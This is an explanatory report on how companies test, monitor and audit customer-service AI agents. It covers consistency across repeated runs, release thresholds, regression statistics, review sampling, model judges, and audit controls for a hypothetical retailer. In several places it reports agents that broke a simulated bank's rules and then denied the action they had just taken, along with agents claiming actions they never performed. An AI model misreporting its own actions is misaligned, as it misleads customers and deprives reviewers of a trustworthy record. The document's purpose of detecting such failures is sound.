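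Microsoft ran each of its 507 tasks 20 times, using models older than the best available at the end of 2026. The table shows three of the 12.

| Model | Average success in a single run | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

The formula for repeated runs applies to a single task and gives badly wrong results when applied to an average over many tasks. If GPT-5.4 had a 65.4 percent chance of solving every task, it would have solved about one task in 5,000 on all 20 runs. It solved 128 of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs, failed 45 on all 20, and had mixed results on the other 334. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 had almost the same average success rate, but Opus was much more likely to repeat a success.

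The retailer could let the agent handle the requests it always gets right, send those it never gets right straight to staff, and require approval for those it sometimes gets right. It could not sort requests this way from an average score alone.

Newer models will have higher scores, but their consistency may not have improved as much. Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models while overall reliability improved only slightly, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach of safety rules in their tests, which is a concern for companies planning to automate refunds.

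Results from another industry are also a poor guide. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 70 percent of runs on Microsoft's retail tasks and 22 percent of runs on car insurance tasks. A vendor's average across many customers could hide a gap this large.

### Setting a release threshold

Before anyone sees the results, the retailer should set the score that the agent must reach, since a manager with a launch date will find reasons to accept any score. Researchers at Princeton University recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety, and consider 90 percent success unacceptable where the agent works without human review. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a reasonable one for policy answers, which go directly to customers. The threshold for refund proposals could be lower because a person still looks at them, but only slightly, given how many wrong proposals approvers let through.

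An agent can meet a failure threshold in a test even if its true failure rate is higher. Suppose the retailer decides that at most 3 percent of refund proposals may be faulty, and the agent fails 6 of 200 cases, exactly 3 percent. The true rate could be between about 1.4 and 6.4 percent. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 3 percent, the retailer could allow at most one failure in the 200 cases.

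This arithmetic assumes that the 200 cases are a random sample of future requests. Most test sets are not, because testers rightly include a larger share of difficult cases than customers send. It is better to report separate scores for ordinary and difficult cases than a combined score, which doesn't show how the agent performs on either.

This kind of test can't rule out rare, serious failures. If the agent leaks no addresses in 200 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, which would mean 300 leaks a week among 20,000 conversations. Showing that the agent leaks less than one address a week would take about 60,000 test conversations without a leak. It is better for the retailer to restrict the agent's software so that it can open only the records of the customer in the conversation. Testers then check that the restriction works, which takes far fewer runs.

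### When the model changes

Companies replace the models under their agents fairly often, and many find this harder than they expected. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven percent said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Of these, 70 percent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13 percent said it took almost none. In 45 percent of cases, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

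Newer models can do worse because engineers fit instructions and tools to the behavior of the model they started with. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that executives often assume a newer model will bring better results, but that it often doesn't. Box now tests models together with the software around them. PayPal has cut back on fine-tuning (training a model further on a company's own examples), partly because it has to repeat the work for each new model.

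The retailer would run its regression tests after such a change. Suppose the agent passed 188 of 200 cases (94 percent) before the update and 180 of 200 (90 percent) after it. If the two runs used separate random samples of cases, this fall could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.3 points to a rise of 1.3. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 94 to 90 percent, the retailer would need about 720 cases in each sample.

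The fall could be due to chance, but if it is real and the refund cases reflect normal business, the agent would make 80 more faulty refund proposals a week.

But a regression test normally uses the same 200 cases both times, so the tester can compare the results case by case. Cases with the same result both times give no evidence of whether the update helped or hurt, so only the changed ones count. If the update made no difference, a changed case is as likely to have gone from fail to pass as from pass to fail. The total falls by eight in every row of the table, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases changed.

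| Cases that changed from pass to fail | Cases that changed from fail to pass | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the update made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 12 | 4 | 8% |
| 19 | 11 | 20% |

In the first row, the paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, gives the tester strong evidence of a decline that comparing separate samples would have missed. The last row shows roughly what to expect if a case's result before the update did not help predict its result afterwards, and pairing has no advantage there.

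An agent's randomness pushes results towards the last row. If the agent passes a case 90 percent of the time, two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time even without an update. The tester can reduce this noise by running each case several times with both models and comparing the success rates. The tester has to run the old model while it is still available, so one who waits for complaints about the new model may have nothing to compare it with.

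The retailer can also read all eight failures individually. If they all involve items bought in a sale, that pattern is more useful than the result of a significance test. A retailer that buys its agent should ask the vendor for notice of every model change and still run the tests on a schedule, as Princeton University advises, to catch unannounced changes.

### What the test tools can do

The large platforms for building agents now include tools for much of this. In 2025, Salesforce's help pages for its Agentforce Testing Center described a test file that lists customer messages with the topic, actions and reply expected for each. Salesforce warned that tests can change customer records and told users to run them in a sandbox, a separate copy of a company's system. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents without much programming, described similar test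 sets with a choice of scoring methods, from an exact match to a model's rating of general quality.

LangSmith, from the software company LangChain, is designed more for programmers. *Evaluating Deep Agents using LangSmith on AWS* (Singh, 2026) shows how to run tests before release with pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs, and then monitor the live agent in the same product. Of these tools, ThinkingBox checks final records most thoroughly, but a company must first build test versions of its own systems, which is the expensive part.

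Someone in a quality department could fill in the Salesforce file without help, but would need an engineer for LangSmith or ThinkingBox. Before relying on any of these tools, the retailer should find out whether it repeats cases, simulates a customer who answers questions, and inspects the records after each run. A tool that only scores replies would have passed the agent that never booked the quiet room.

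Companies seem to be buying such tools even as they become more cautious about relying on them. Plumb reports that use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 percent of respondents in July 2026 to 59 percent in August, though here too the change may partly reflect who answered.

### How many companies run such tests

The most widely quoted figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. Of the respondents, 52.4 percent said they ran evaluations on test sets before release, and 29.5 percent said they did no evaluation. Among respondents with agents in live use, 22.8 percent did no evaluation.

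These figures probably overstate testing. LangChain sells test tools, and people who answer its surveys are more likely than most to be interested in them. Sixty-three percent of respondents worked in technology and almost half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, so the results are weak evidence about a typical retailer or bank. The interviews by Pan and colleagues also suggest a lower share, since three quarters of the teams had no test set. That sample is tiny, but an interviewer can ask what a team actually does, while a survey respondent can count a spreadsheet of ten questions as a test set.

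Later surveys cover the results of testing more than its frequency. Plumb reports that in the August 2026 survey, 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test before release said that, in the past year, at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. An earlier survey in the series, which Machine Learning Times republished, put the share at 50 percent of all organisations. Because the two figures have different bases, they don't establish a rise. A company that released 30 features would be counted after a single failure, so the figures also don't mean that tests fail more often than they work. They do show that passing a test doesn't reliably prevent failures that customers see.

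Many companies can't tell how good their agents' work is, even after release. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of IT professionals in which 62 percent used agents to diagnose outages and 56 percent couldn't measure the quality of the output.

Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, presents a survey of 260 engineers, architects and executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sixty-four percent said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support, as did 75 percent of the software developers and engineers. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies seem unprepared. The question was about support for live agents, which is broader than testing, so the 64 percent does not measure how many organisations skipped tests.

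In the same survey, only 46 percent of the engineers and architects said that their organisation had documented and agreed criteria for when an agent is ready for release, compared with 58 percent of the leaders. Some leaders evidently believe their organisation has criteria that the people doing the work have never seen. At the retailer, a tester who finds a 90 percent success rate two days before launch can stop the release only if someone has already written down that 90 percent is too low.

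## Sampling and scoring an agent's live work

Once the agent is live, the retailer has 20,000 new conversations a week to check and no list of right answers to check them against. Contact centres have long had the same problem with human staff, and they usually score a small sample of conversations on a form.

### How contact centres check human staff

ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026) describes quality management as a cycle in which the centre records conversations, reviewers score some of them, supervisors coach staff on the problems found, and managers use the combined results to decide what to change. Of the 207 US managers in the survey, 96 percent used call recording, and 72 percent of those recorded every call. Team leaders do much of the scoring, but in ContactBabel's *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), 78 percent of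 respondents from large centres also had a dedicated quality team.

Reviewers check only a small share of the conversations a contact centre records. Traditional programmes often cover 2 to 5 percent, according to McNair and Webber (2026), in *AI Quality Monitoring in Contact Centers*. Hutchison (2025), in *AI*, an article for a trade magazine, puts the share at 1 to 2 percent in many centres. Robinson, in *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month*, counts by employee instead. He reports a March 2013 poll of 115 people in which the most common answer was two to four calls per employee a month, and two thirds monitored six or fewer. These figures are rough, because the poll is old and McNair, Webber and Hutchison work for companies that sell help with quality monitoring.

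The scoring form lists what a good conversation should contain, such as an identity check, a correct answer and a polite closing. Many forms separate critical errors, which fail the whole conversation, from minor ones. For example, a conversation fails if the employee gives out another customer's address, even if the employee was polite throughout.

COPC, a consultancy, publishes a customer experience standard that dates from 1996 and certifies contact centres against it. COPC's *RevealCX* lists the expectations for monitoring in Release 7.0 of the standard. A centre should measure accuracy separately for errors critical to the customer, the business and legal compliance. It should train its reviewers and compare their scores with a reference, item by item. It should also coach employees on every conversation that misses the target and on some that pass, and monitor people more often after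 a failure.

Comparing reviewers' scores with a reference is called calibration. In a typical session, several reviewers score the same conversation separately and compare their answers with those of an expert in that line of business. They discuss the differences and agree on how to apply the form. Without such sessions, an employee's score may depend on which reviewer picked the call.

COPC's *High Performance Management Techniques Student Manual* (2024) says quality staff need a random sample of calls to measure the business. Even choosing a fixed number of calls per employee biases the sample, because calls taken by less busy employees are then more likely to be chosen. To coach individuals, team leaders can choose calls by risk. The manual warns against scoring an employee on fewer than about 250 reviews, which would take more than five years to collect at four reviews a month.

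Managers think these programmes work best for coaching. In the US survey, 65 percent rated quality assurance very effective for evaluating employees and their training needs, but only 12 percent for providing insight that the rest of the organisation uses. Forty percent rated it very effective for incoming calls, 33 percent for web chat and 15 percent for email. These weaknesses matter for AI agents, which often work in writing and usually need someone outside the contact centre to fix their faults.

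### What changes when the worker is an agent

An agent that retrieves an outdated policy page can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas one employee's mistake reaches only that employee's customers. Suppose 400 customers a week ask a retailer's agent about the returns period, and it wrongly tells them they have 60 days to return a coat. A random sample of 200 conversations would almost certainly include at least one of these, so the retailer would find the fault quickly, but hundreds of customers would already have the promise in writing.

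Because a single agent handles so many conversations, the retailer can collect the 250 reviews that COPC recommends in little more than a week. But the score applies only until someone changes the model, the instructions or the policy page.

When an agent makes a mistake, somebody corrects the policy page, rewrites an instruction or removes a permission instead of coaching an employee, and the tester adds the failed conversation to the regression tests. Finding the cause was always part of a reviewer's job. *Monitor Quality*, archived US government guidance, told reviewers to distinguish an employee's poor performance from a fault in the service process. A reviewer who records only that an agent's answer was wrong has skipped the more useful part of the review, which is finding out why.

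Colvin (2026), in *COPC Inc. Announces the New COPC Customer Experience (CX) Standard, Release 8.0*, presents the new version of COPC's standard as a single framework for staff and AI. According to COPC's *Key Updates at a glance*, AI systems must meet the same training and verification requirements as people, and centres must take any person or technology that makes frequent errors off customer work until they have dealt with the problem. All COPC certifications will use this release from January 2027, according to its *Release 8.0 Frequently Asked Questions*. The rule about frequent errors is harder to apply to an agent. Taking one employee off the phones barely affects the queue, but switching off the retailer's agent would send 20,000 conversations a week to staff. The retailer therefore needs a way to switch off one task, such as returns questions, and leave the rest running.

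Reviewers must also check the agent's tool calls, because the conversation may contradict them. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran agents on four open-weight models in a simulated bank and scored 3,120 conversations from the log of executed actions. The agents broke the bank's rules in 287 conversations, and in 26 percent of those the agent denied the action it had just taken. Typically, a customer wanted to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit, and the agent processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it could not process the request, which a reviewer reading only the transcript would have recorded as a correct refusal.

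The exact share is uncertain because the customer's second message followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the denial, and because the models were of moderate size with their reasoning mode switched off. Unlike Microsoft's hotel agent, these agents almost never claimed to have done something they had not done, so a reviewer should look for both false denials and false claims. An agent can also reach the right outcome without following the required process. Huyut cites CXBench, a test of regulated customer-service work, in which this was true of 80 percent of the runs with the right outcome.

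*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a form for scoring such work, with scales from 1 to 5 for following the prescribed steps, using tools correctly and respecting limits such as identity checks. A separate item records whether the agent claimed to have taken an action without a successful tool call. Scorers judge the agent only on information it could see, so if it quotes an outdated policy page, the fault lies with whoever maintains the page.

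The retailer's form might look like this:

| Question | Where the reviewer looks | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Does every policy statement match the current policy? | Transcript and returns policy | Critical |
| Do the refund and its reason match the order? | Order, policy and payment record | Critical |
| Do the replies contain only this customer's data? | Transcript and customer record | Critical |
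| Did the agent use only the tools and records it needed? | Log of tool calls | Critical |
| Does the agent's account of its actions match the log? | Transcript and log | Critical |
| Is the reply clear and polite? | Transcript | Minor |

A reviewer can answer only the last question from the transcript alone. If the full form takes six minutes, 200 conversations take 20 hours.

### How many conversations to read

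Suppose a failure occurs in a proportion p of conversations, and reviewers pick n conversations at random. Each conversation is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 1 percent sample at the retailer is 200 conversations a week. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it in a week's sample is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18 percent.

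| How often the failure occurs | Conversations affected each week | Chance of seeing it in a sample of 200 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 87% | 299 |
| 1 in 200 | 100 | 63% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 18% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2% | 29,956 |

What matters here is the number of conversations in the sample, and the percentage is almost irrelevant. A company with two million conversations a week would also need about 3,000 to find a failure that occurs once in 1,000. (When the sample is a large part of the total, slightly fewer will do: about 2,800 from a single week's 20,000.)

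Reading 3,000 conversations would take 300 hours, which is a week's work for ten reviewers at 30 hours each. A retailer that kept to 200 a week would need 15 weeks to read 3,000, and by then the failure would have affected about 300 customers. That number may be acceptable if the failure is a clumsy explanation of delivery times, but not if it is a leaked address. The limit on the agent's access to records has to prevent those leaks.

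If the sample contains no failures, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this "rule of three", a retailer that finds no failures in n conversations can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. For 200 conversations the limit is 1.5 percent, the same as for a release test of that size. If the agent is unchanged and ten weekly samples contain no failures, the limit falls to 0.15 percent, which still allows up to 30 failures a week.

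### Choosing conversations by risk

Reviewers can find more faults per hour by starting with the cases where they expect trouble, such as complaints, transfers to staff and large refunds. ContactBabel makes a similar argument about human staff in its US guide, saying that most of the benefit comes from studying the best and worst calls and that a small random sample is unlikely to include either.

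The cost is that the share of faulty conversations in such a sample no longer measures the agent's error rate. Suppose 1,000 of the week's conversations meet one of the risk criteria. Reviewers read 100 of these and find 10 faulty, then read 100 of the other 19,000 and find one. They have found 11 faults in 200 conversations, or 5.5 percent. To estimate the overall rate, the retailer must weight each group by its size:

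(1,000 × 10% + 19,000 × 1%) / 20,000 = 1.45%

The unweighted figure is nearly four times too high. It would also rise if reviewers read more complaints next month, even if the agent had not changed. The weighted figure is less biased but still imprecise, because one fault in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent.

Risk criteria also miss errors that please the customer. A customer wrongly told they have 60 days to return a coat does not complain or ask for a supervisor. The retailer therefore has to keep part of the sample random. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues do the same, sending experts some high-scoring answers along with the doubtful ones.

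### Agreement between reviewers

These calculations hold only if reviewers recognise a failure when they read one. Companies can test this by giving two reviewers the same conversations, but the reviewers' agreement rate is misleading when failures are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 1 percent of conversations at random will agree on about 98 percent of them, because both pass nearly every conversation.

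Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two reviewers read the same 80 conversations and agreed on 72, or 90 percent. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9. If they had flagged at random at those rates, they would both have flagged a given conversation with probability 15/80 × 9/80 and both have passed it with probability 65/80 × 71/80, so they would have agreed with probability 0.742. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or 0.61.

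A reviewer can miss many faults even when two reviewers' agreement reaches a kappa of 0.61, which researchers commonly describe as "substantial." Both reviewers flagged the same eight conversations and disagreed about eight more, and seven of the disagreements were real faults that one of them had missed. The reviewer who flagged nine conversations therefore found at most 9 of 15 real faults, or 60 percent. If the retailer's reviewers did no better, they would need to read nearly 5,000 conversations, instead of 3,000, for a 95 percent chance of noticing a failure that occurs once in 1,000.

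A calibration set needs enough faulty conversations to test whether reviewers agree on faults. Fifty random conversations might contain one or none, so the retailer should add known failures from earlier weeks. It should also keep comparing reviewers with an expert, because two reviewers who both rely on last year's returns policy can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still be wrong every time.

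### Model judges

A model judge can score all 20,000 conversations. The retailer gives it the transcript, the log of tool calls, the current policy and the form, and it returns a score and a reason for each item on the form. Scoring every conversation removes sampling error, but the judge still makes scoring errors.

Judges seem to have improved considerably since early 2025. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested them on agents that use websites and found that at least 30 percent of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. *SkillForgeBench* (October 2026) reported that a judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with human reviewers on 96 percent of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other almost as often as either disagreed with the humans. *iPrefBench* (2026) found similar agreement on 100 runs of phone agents, at 95.7 percent with a kappa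 of 0.89.

Other results are more mixed. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 records of agents at work, and the judges' kappa with them on the development set ranged from 0.64 to 0.86, depending on the criterion. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a judge with four people who graded 128 runs between them, and found a kappa of at least 0.64 with each. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which raises the figures.

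These studies used different tasks and scoring methods, so the rise in scores is only a rough measure of progress. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Huyut checked two judges against his own blind scoring of 100 conversations, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The kappas were 0.81 and 0.92 when the question was whether the agent had denied an action it took. Neither exceeded 0.09 when the question was whether the agent had otherwise misrepresented the status of a request, and he discarded those results. A retailer will get better answers by asking whether the returns period in the reply matches the policy than by asking whether the reply was misleading.

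McNair and Webber see a similar pattern in contact centres, where automated tools score greetings and scripts more reliably than whether the customer's problem was solved. In their example, an agent politely refuses a customer's refund request, following the policy exactly. The conversation would pass if scored on procedure but fail if scored on the customer's outcome. Both scores are useful because a pass on procedure shows that the agent followed the policy, and a fail on outcome may mean the policy needs attention.

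A judge can also share the agent's weaknesses. In one of Huyut's arrangements, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action before it took effect. This reduced rule violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent of conversations, but agents handled 66.7 percent of loan withdrawals correctly with or without the reviewer, probably because both copies miscounted the days. The retailer should use ordinary code to calculate its 30-day returns deadline, both in the agent and in the check.

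### Correcting for a judge's errors

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the proportion of faulty conversations that it flags, and specificity is the proportion of sound conversations that it passes. The flagged rate combines correct flags with false ones:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

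Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds confidence intervals, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its statistical properties.

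Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 6 percent of conversations. The true rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 1.3 percent. In a week of 20,000 conversations, the numbers are roughly these:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversations | 213 | 53 | 266 |
| Sound conversations | 987 | 18,747 | 19,734 |
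| Total | 1,200 | 18,800 | 20,000 |

Only 213 of the 1,200 flags, or about 18 percent, mark real errors. A manager who took the flagged rate as the error rate would think the agent makes more than four times as many errors as it does.

The corrected figure is sensitive to small changes in the judge's specificity. If specificity were 0.94, the formula would give a true rate of zero, and if it were 0.96, the true rate would be 2.6 percent. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, reviewers would have to read about 7,300 sound conversations, which would take 730 hours.

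*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty grows rapidly as the judge's sensitivity and specificity fall, and that using one set of calibration results for several models can create a false difference between them. A judge that the retailer calibrated on the old model's conversations may make different errors on the new model's, for instance because the new replies are longer. The retailer could then mistake a change in the judge's errors for a change in the agent's performance.

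Despite these problems, the judge can help a company find faults. Reviewers who spend ten hours reading 100 flagged conversations would find about 18 real faults, compared with one or two in 100 random conversations. They also need to read some conversations that the judge passed. In this example, only about one in 350 of those is faulty, so reviewers would need to read more than 1,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

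Someone also has to receive the flags. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent with a judge that scored how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. A separate automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In an earlier, overlapping batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring problems.

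The judge had flagged much of this. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping basket or the step where the customer confirms the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice because the form had no suitable category. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores.

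A program generated these conversations and included many difficult ones, so the gate might catch a larger share of problems among ordinary customers, but the lesson about the form and the gate doesn't depend on the mix. The correction formula can't correct the results of such a system either, because when nothing is flagged it estimates the true rate as zero or less, whatever the agent has done.

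### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two companies changed course after automating customer service, even though the results they had announced looked good. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in a February 2024 press release that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. It also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent and that a typical request took less than two minutes, down from 11.

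In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, and later that year reported that the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 employees.

Siemiatkowski did not say which measure had fallen, so his remarks are not evidence that Klarna sampled badly. An average satisfaction score could have stayed level while customers with complicated problems fared worse, since simple questions make up much of the volume. Alternatively, Klarna's reviewers may have reported poor conversations and been overruled because of the savings. The public learned of the problem from the chief executive, and it is unclear who told him.

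The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal is better documented. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone lines, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and kept the jobs, as ABC News and Bloomberg reported. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

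The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls if the bot took 2,000 a week away from staff while demand grew by more than that. The people answering the phones noticed the problem. Reviewers could have read all the bot's conversations without learning that customers were waiting in the phone queue.

The retailer therefore needs some measures from outside the agent's conversations. McNair and Webber recommend checking automated scores against repeat contacts and customer satisfaction, and the Australian case is a reason to add total call volume and staff overtime. If the agent marks a kettle refund as complete and the customer phones about the same order within a week, the call should count against the score. The retailer may discover a wrong promise about returns only when the customer brings the coat back, so shop staff also need a simple way to report what the agent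 told the customer.

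## Reviews by risk teams and internal auditors

The Commonwealth Bank's managers judged their own voice bot a success and learned they were wrong only through a union dispute. Most large companies have a risk and compliance team and internal auditors, who could object sooner because they don't run the service.

The risk team usually reviews an agent before release. At the retailer, the head of customer service would send the compliance officer a description of the agent's work, the tools and data it can use, its test results and the name of the person who can switch it off. The officer might allow refunds of up to £100 and refuse access to saved card details. After release, the team reads incident reports and checks that its limits are still in place. Because the team chose those limits, it is badly placed to judge whether they were right. Internal auditors later examine the whole arrangement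 over a fixed period, including the risk team's decisions.

### The rules for an audit

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, govern how auditors plan, carry out and report each audit. Auditors must assess the risks of the activity they are reviewing, set objectives, scope and criteria, and gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. They must also keep a record that would let another auditor reach the same conclusions. These professional rules are general enough to apply equally to a warehouse, a payroll or an AI agent.

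Topical Requirements add mandatory rules for auditing particular subjects. According to IIA Belgium's *Topical Requirements for internal auditing* (2026), auditors must apply one when its subject is in the audit plan or comes up during another audit, or when someone requests an audit of it outside the plan. They must document that they considered each item and explain in writing any they leave out.

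The first Topical Requirement covers cybersecurity and took effect in February 2026. It would almost certainly apply to an audit of the retailer's agent, because the agent logs in to systems that hold customer data. It should help the auditor with a leaked address or an unauthorised change to a delivery address, but it will help much less with the false promise of a 60-day return, because a secure agent can still misquote the policy.

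The Institute offers guidance on AI in its AI Auditing Framework, which it updated in 2024 and which divides the subject into governance, management and internal audit. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announces support tools for the framework, including questionnaires for managers, risk managers, the audit committee and the board. The August 2026 announcement also lists research, webinars and training but no Topical Requirement for AI, which suggests that none existed by then. The Institute published a prompting guide the same month, but it is for auditors who use AI in their own work, not for auditing AI.

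Auditors can reasonably start with questionnaires, but the answers are people's descriptions of their own work. If the head of customer service writes that staff approve every refund, the auditor has to compare that answer with the payment records.

### Finding the agents

Suppose the retailer's auditors begin work in October and examine the 13 weeks from July to September, which include about 260,000 conversations and 26,000 refund proposals. They first find out which agents the company has by asking for the official register of AI systems, then looking for agents missing from it.

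Invoices and card payments show which AI vendors the retailer pays. The list of accounts that software uses to log in to the order and payment systems shows which programs can reach customer data. Vendors may also have added agents to products the retailer already owned, so the auditors ask system owners which features are switched on.

In this example, the register lists only the service agent, but the login list has a second account that can read customer records. It belongs to a trial that the marketing team ran in the spring. Nobody closed the account, and nobody now admits to owning it. The auditors conclude that the board has been working from an incomplete register. They can't be sure they have found every use of AI, because an employee who pastes customer messages into a personal AI account leaves no invoice and no login to the order system, though the company's network logs may show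 the visits.

### Ranking risks and setting criteria

The auditors next rank what could go wrong by how often it might happen and how much harm it would do. Rough arithmetic may show that wrong answers about returns lose more money than refund errors. If 60 faulty refund proposals a week are wrong by an average of £20, they cost at most £1,200, even if approvers stop none. If the agent gives 400 customers a week the wrong returns period, and 20 of them bring back an £80 coat that the shop should have refused, the cost is £1,600, and no approver sees what the agent promised them. A leaked address costs little until it reaches someone who means the customer harm, so the auditors rank it by severity rather than expected cost.

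Based on this ranking, the auditors decide to examine the service agent's access to data, its policy answers, its refunds and how staff change the agent. They ask the IT department to close the marketing account at once, and they leave it for a separate audit. They also leave out the training of the underlying model, because the retailer has no access to it.

An audit also needs criteria, the standards against which auditors judge what happened. For the retailer, these would include the returns policy in force on each day of the quarter, the approved list of the agent's permissions, the written release threshold, the refund limits and data protection law. Without criteria, an auditor who finds that the agent passed 91 percent of its tests cannot judge whether that is a success or a failure.

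Many companies lack such criteria. Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* reports that 63 percent of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. The exact share is uncertain because Optro sells audit software and has an interest in such findings. Where managers have no adequate criteria, the Standards require auditors to identify suitable ones in discussion with senior managers or the board. This may be the most useful part of the audit, because someone has to decide how many wrong refunds are acceptable.

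### Testing the design of each control

An auditor tests a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or catch the failure it targets if everyone followed it exactly. The auditor usually does this with a walkthrough, tracing one case from start to finish. For a refund on a broken kettle, the auditor reads the customer's message, the log entry showing that the agent retrieved the order, the agent's proposed refund, the approver's decision and the payment record.

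In the walkthrough, the auditor might find that the approval record contains only the final amount, so there is no way to tell whether the approver corrected the agent's figure or accepted it. The auditor might also find that the agent's account has permission to change delivery addresses, even though its instructions forbid it.

The auditor can report the second fault without taking a sample. Even if the log shows no changed addresses all quarter, the company was relying on the agent to follow instructions. The auditor then samples only the controls whose design could work.

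### Testing whether the controls worked

For each remaining control, the auditors ask for records that would look different if the control had failed.

| Control | Evidence requested | Test | Conclusion the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only the current customer's records | Permission settings, their change history and the access log | Try to open another customer's record from the agent's account in the test copy, and search the log for mismatches | If the attempt fails, the settings never changed and the log has no mismatches, the limit held all quarter |
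| Testers run the test set before every change | A list of changes to the model, instructions, tools and policy pages, with dated test results | Match each change to an earlier test that met the threshold | Any change without a match put an untested version in front of customers |
| Staff approve refunds before payment | Approval and payment records | Match all payments to approvals by computer, then recalculate 60 refunds by hand | The match shows that somebody approved each refund, and the recalculation gives some evidence of whether the amounts were right |
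| Reviewers score 200 conversations a week | Sampling lists and completed forms | Check all 13 weeks, then score 60 of the conversations again | Missing forms show skipped reviews, and different scores show faults that reviewers missed |
| Managers can switch off one task | The record of the last drill | Watch a new drill | The drill shows whether the switch works and how long it takes |

Some checks no longer require sampling. A short program can compare all 26,000 proposals with the approvals and payments, and list every refund that exceeded the price of the order or repeated an earlier one. It can also measure how long each approval took. If a third of approvals came within five seconds of the screen opening, the approvers can't have checked those orders.

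Auditors prefer to export a log themselves rather than accept a screenshot from the team under review. They should give no weight to the agent's own account of its actions, because the agents in Huyut's simulated bank often denied what they had just done. A vendor that hosts the agent may delete logs after 30 days, so an audit that starts in October would have no record of July. Auditors therefore need to request the logs before the period under audit begins, and the vendor contract has to give them that right.

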